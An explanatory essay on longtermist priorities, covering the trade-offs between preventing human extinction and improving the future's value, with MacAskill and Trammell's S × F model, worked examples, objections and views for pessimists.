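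Trade works much less well when everyone's preferences are linear, and people with the most similar moral views can find it hardest to compromise. Two believers who agree that worship matters most, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. If altruists start with 10% of the resources held by people with linear preferences, they may have little more than that after trading. They could lose part of what they have to extortion, and in a dictatorship there might be nobody with the right values to trade with.

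In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, after studying them in more depth. He based these estimates on judgement rather than a model. The two later estimates are close to Christiano's 2013 guess that a mixture of humanity's long-term aims would be about ten times worse than his own values.

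An expected value of 10% could mean that the future is certain to achieve a tenth of its potential. It could also mean a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future and a nine-in-ten chance of one that achieves almost nothing. In the first case, the value would come from altruists with a modest share of the resources, as the cheap altruism argument predicts. In the second, a near-best future would probably come from widespread agreement about what is best, which weak altruism can't provide.

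### When people disagree about what is at stake

Someone may be unsure whether value is linear or has a ceiling. In a common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all happy, free and at peace, but they stay in our solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine three moral views: one linear, one with a ceiling and a floor, and one with a ceiling but practically no floor. In their illustration, this utopia achieves 0.01% of the best possible value on the linear view and 80% on the other two. With equal confidence in each view, the average is about 53%.

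That average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. It may matter more on the linear view, where billions of galaxies' worth of good is at stake, than on a view with a low ceiling on value, where little more than a solar system's worth is.

The choice between plans can depend on how the stakes on different views are compared. Suppose a cautious plan gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On the linear view, the cautious plan is worth 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. If value has upper and lower limits, the cautious plan is better, at 0.77 to 0.6. With effectively no lower limit, the worst future scores −10,000, so the ambitious plan scores about −999.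 When these views are weighed together, the cautious plan is far better if the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. The ambitious plan can be better if more is at stake on the linear view. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best methods of comparison give the linear view more influence over choices among good futures, but they don't insist on this.

Someone who thinks value probably has a ceiling therefore still needs a reason to give the linear view little influence before they can set aside the 99% of potential value that weak altruists would miss.

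### Preventing extinction or improving the future

Someone who is confident that cheap altruism will make the future excellent should care mainly about humanity's survival, because they expect an abundant civilization to turn out well. The more someone doubts this, the more reason they have to work on people's values and on the institutions that will decide how to use the stars.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, models the expected value of the future as roughly S × F. S is the chance of surviving this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the best that humanity could realistically achieve. If S is 80% and F is 10%, making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of that best achievable value. Raising F to 100% instead would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from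 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

In general, the ratio of the potential gain from improving the future to the potential gain from securing it is S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)).

| Chance of survival (S) | Value if we survive (F) | Gain from perfecting the future, relative to ensuring survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 80% | 1 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
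| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

Survival matters more only if F is higher than S. An optimist who thinks abundance will produce 90% of the best possible value should therefore prioritize preventing extinction, unless they are more than 90% confident of survival.

In this model, "surviving" excludes any outcome that fixes the value of the future within 0.1 percentage points of zero, whether or not people are alive. If every owner gave away a millionth of a galaxy and the rest of the stars did no good or harm, trillions of people might live wonderful lives. On a linear view, this would still count as a failure to survive, because the future would have achieved only 0.0001% of its potential.

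### Objections to the calculation

The comparison doesn't favour improvement for people who think a catastrophe is very likely. If S were 5% and F were 10%, ensuring survival would be worth about twice as much as perfecting the future. MacAskill accepts this in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his summary of the series. In another discussion with the same title, he says the 20% risk in his example is slightly higher than his own estimate.

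Nobody can guarantee survival or make the future perfect, so the comparison depends on how much a given effort can improve the chances of survival or the quality of the future. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than ensuring survival, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. They expect these factors to roughly cancel, and they estimate that improving the future is about 100 times greater in scale. Taken literally, these numbers would make it about 100 times better than ensuring survival as a use of resources, but MacAskill and Trammell claim only that the two are of comparable priority. That caution seems right, because they trust their estimate of difficulty least.

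They think improvement is more neglected than survival because almost everyone wants to stay alive. By the US government's usual measure of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, Americans should be willing to spend more than $1 trillion to cut by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill expects clear warnings to prompt some of this spending, whereas few people would pay to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. A commenter on his summary replied that people routinely neglect threats to their own lives. Ageing has killed nearly everyone who escaped other causes of death, but most people spend more on their local sports team than on research into preventing it.

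Another commenter argued that improving the future is the safer choice because survival might be bad. Raising F always helps, but raising S makes things worse if F is negative. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to raise F. For instance, legal rights for digital minds might protect them from abuse but also let them outvote humans almost immediately. MacAskill agreed with both points.

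MacAskill and Trammell add that people who prevent a catastrophe should expect the world they have saved to be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. But if someone stops a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run. Its expected F is then 1.9%, so saving it does only about a fifth as much good as the averages suggest. Higher risk could also go with a higher F, though they find this less convincing. For example, if far more efficient computer programs are possible than we now know of, AI might be more dangerous, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same hardware.

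jackva, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the debate has much practical importance, because few projects predictably affect extinction without affecting other risks as well. Some do seem different enough for it to matter, such as stockpiling protective equipment against pandemics and writing rules for who may claim other stars. But work on peace between great powers could help with both survival and what comes after it.

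### What pessimists should do

People who expect the future to be bad may still have reason to prevent human extinction, depending on what would happen without us. Suppose someone values a future in which humans settle space at −10, and one in which aliens or a later species from Earth do so at −20. If there is a 60% chance that others would take our place, extinction has an expected value of −12, which is worse than survival. A pessimist should prefer human survival if a future settled by others would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours, where p is the chance that others would settle space if we didn't. It is hard to be confident that this condition holds, because others would probably arrive later and reach fewer galaxies, and they might fill them with things that are neither good nor bad.

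Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that most work against extinction makes smaller disasters less likely. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions could leave the survivors poorer, crueller and more willing to rush dangerous technologies. By their rough estimate, preventing such disasters adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. Even on the views most sceptical that survival is good, they think this work is roughly neutral rather than harmful. Trying to cause extinction, by contrast, would be violent, would risk leaving survivors in a worse world, and would destroy the trust that people who care about suffering need in order to bargain with everyone else.

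Another possible reason to favour survival is that wiser descendants could decide not to settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz test this with made-up numbers for a hypothetical person who is equally unsure whether to adopt a suffering-focused view or a balanced one, and whether future decision-makers will be good or indifferent.

| | Indifferent decision-makers | Good decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
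| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The average is −3.75. If good decision-makers who reached the suffering-focused view stayed at home, their −10 would become zero and the average would rise to −1.25. The option to stay at home wouldn't change the worst outcome, the −100, because indifferent decision-makers wouldn't take it.

Someone who thinks altruists will control only a tiny share of the stars might conclude that they should seize as many as possible. Forethought considers a person with a billionth of all power who could increase it a hundredfold. If nobody else will ever share their values, the extra power might add about a millionth of the value they could achieve with total control. But if many people would come to share those values, the person could probably do more good by slightly improving the odds of survival or the quality of the future for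 everyone. If F is 10%, improving the odds of survival by one part in 100,000 would do as much good as the hundredfold increase in power.

MacAskill would prefer to aim for a society that can find its way to a near-best future without deciding now what that future will be. He would keep power from concentrating in a few hands, make early decisions about space temporary, and give many moral views a chance to develop. The case for these measures doesn't depend on whether people are slightly kind or whether value is linear. If most owners turn out to be generous, they could cooperate in such a society, and if only a few do, those few would have time to persuade the others and something to trade.
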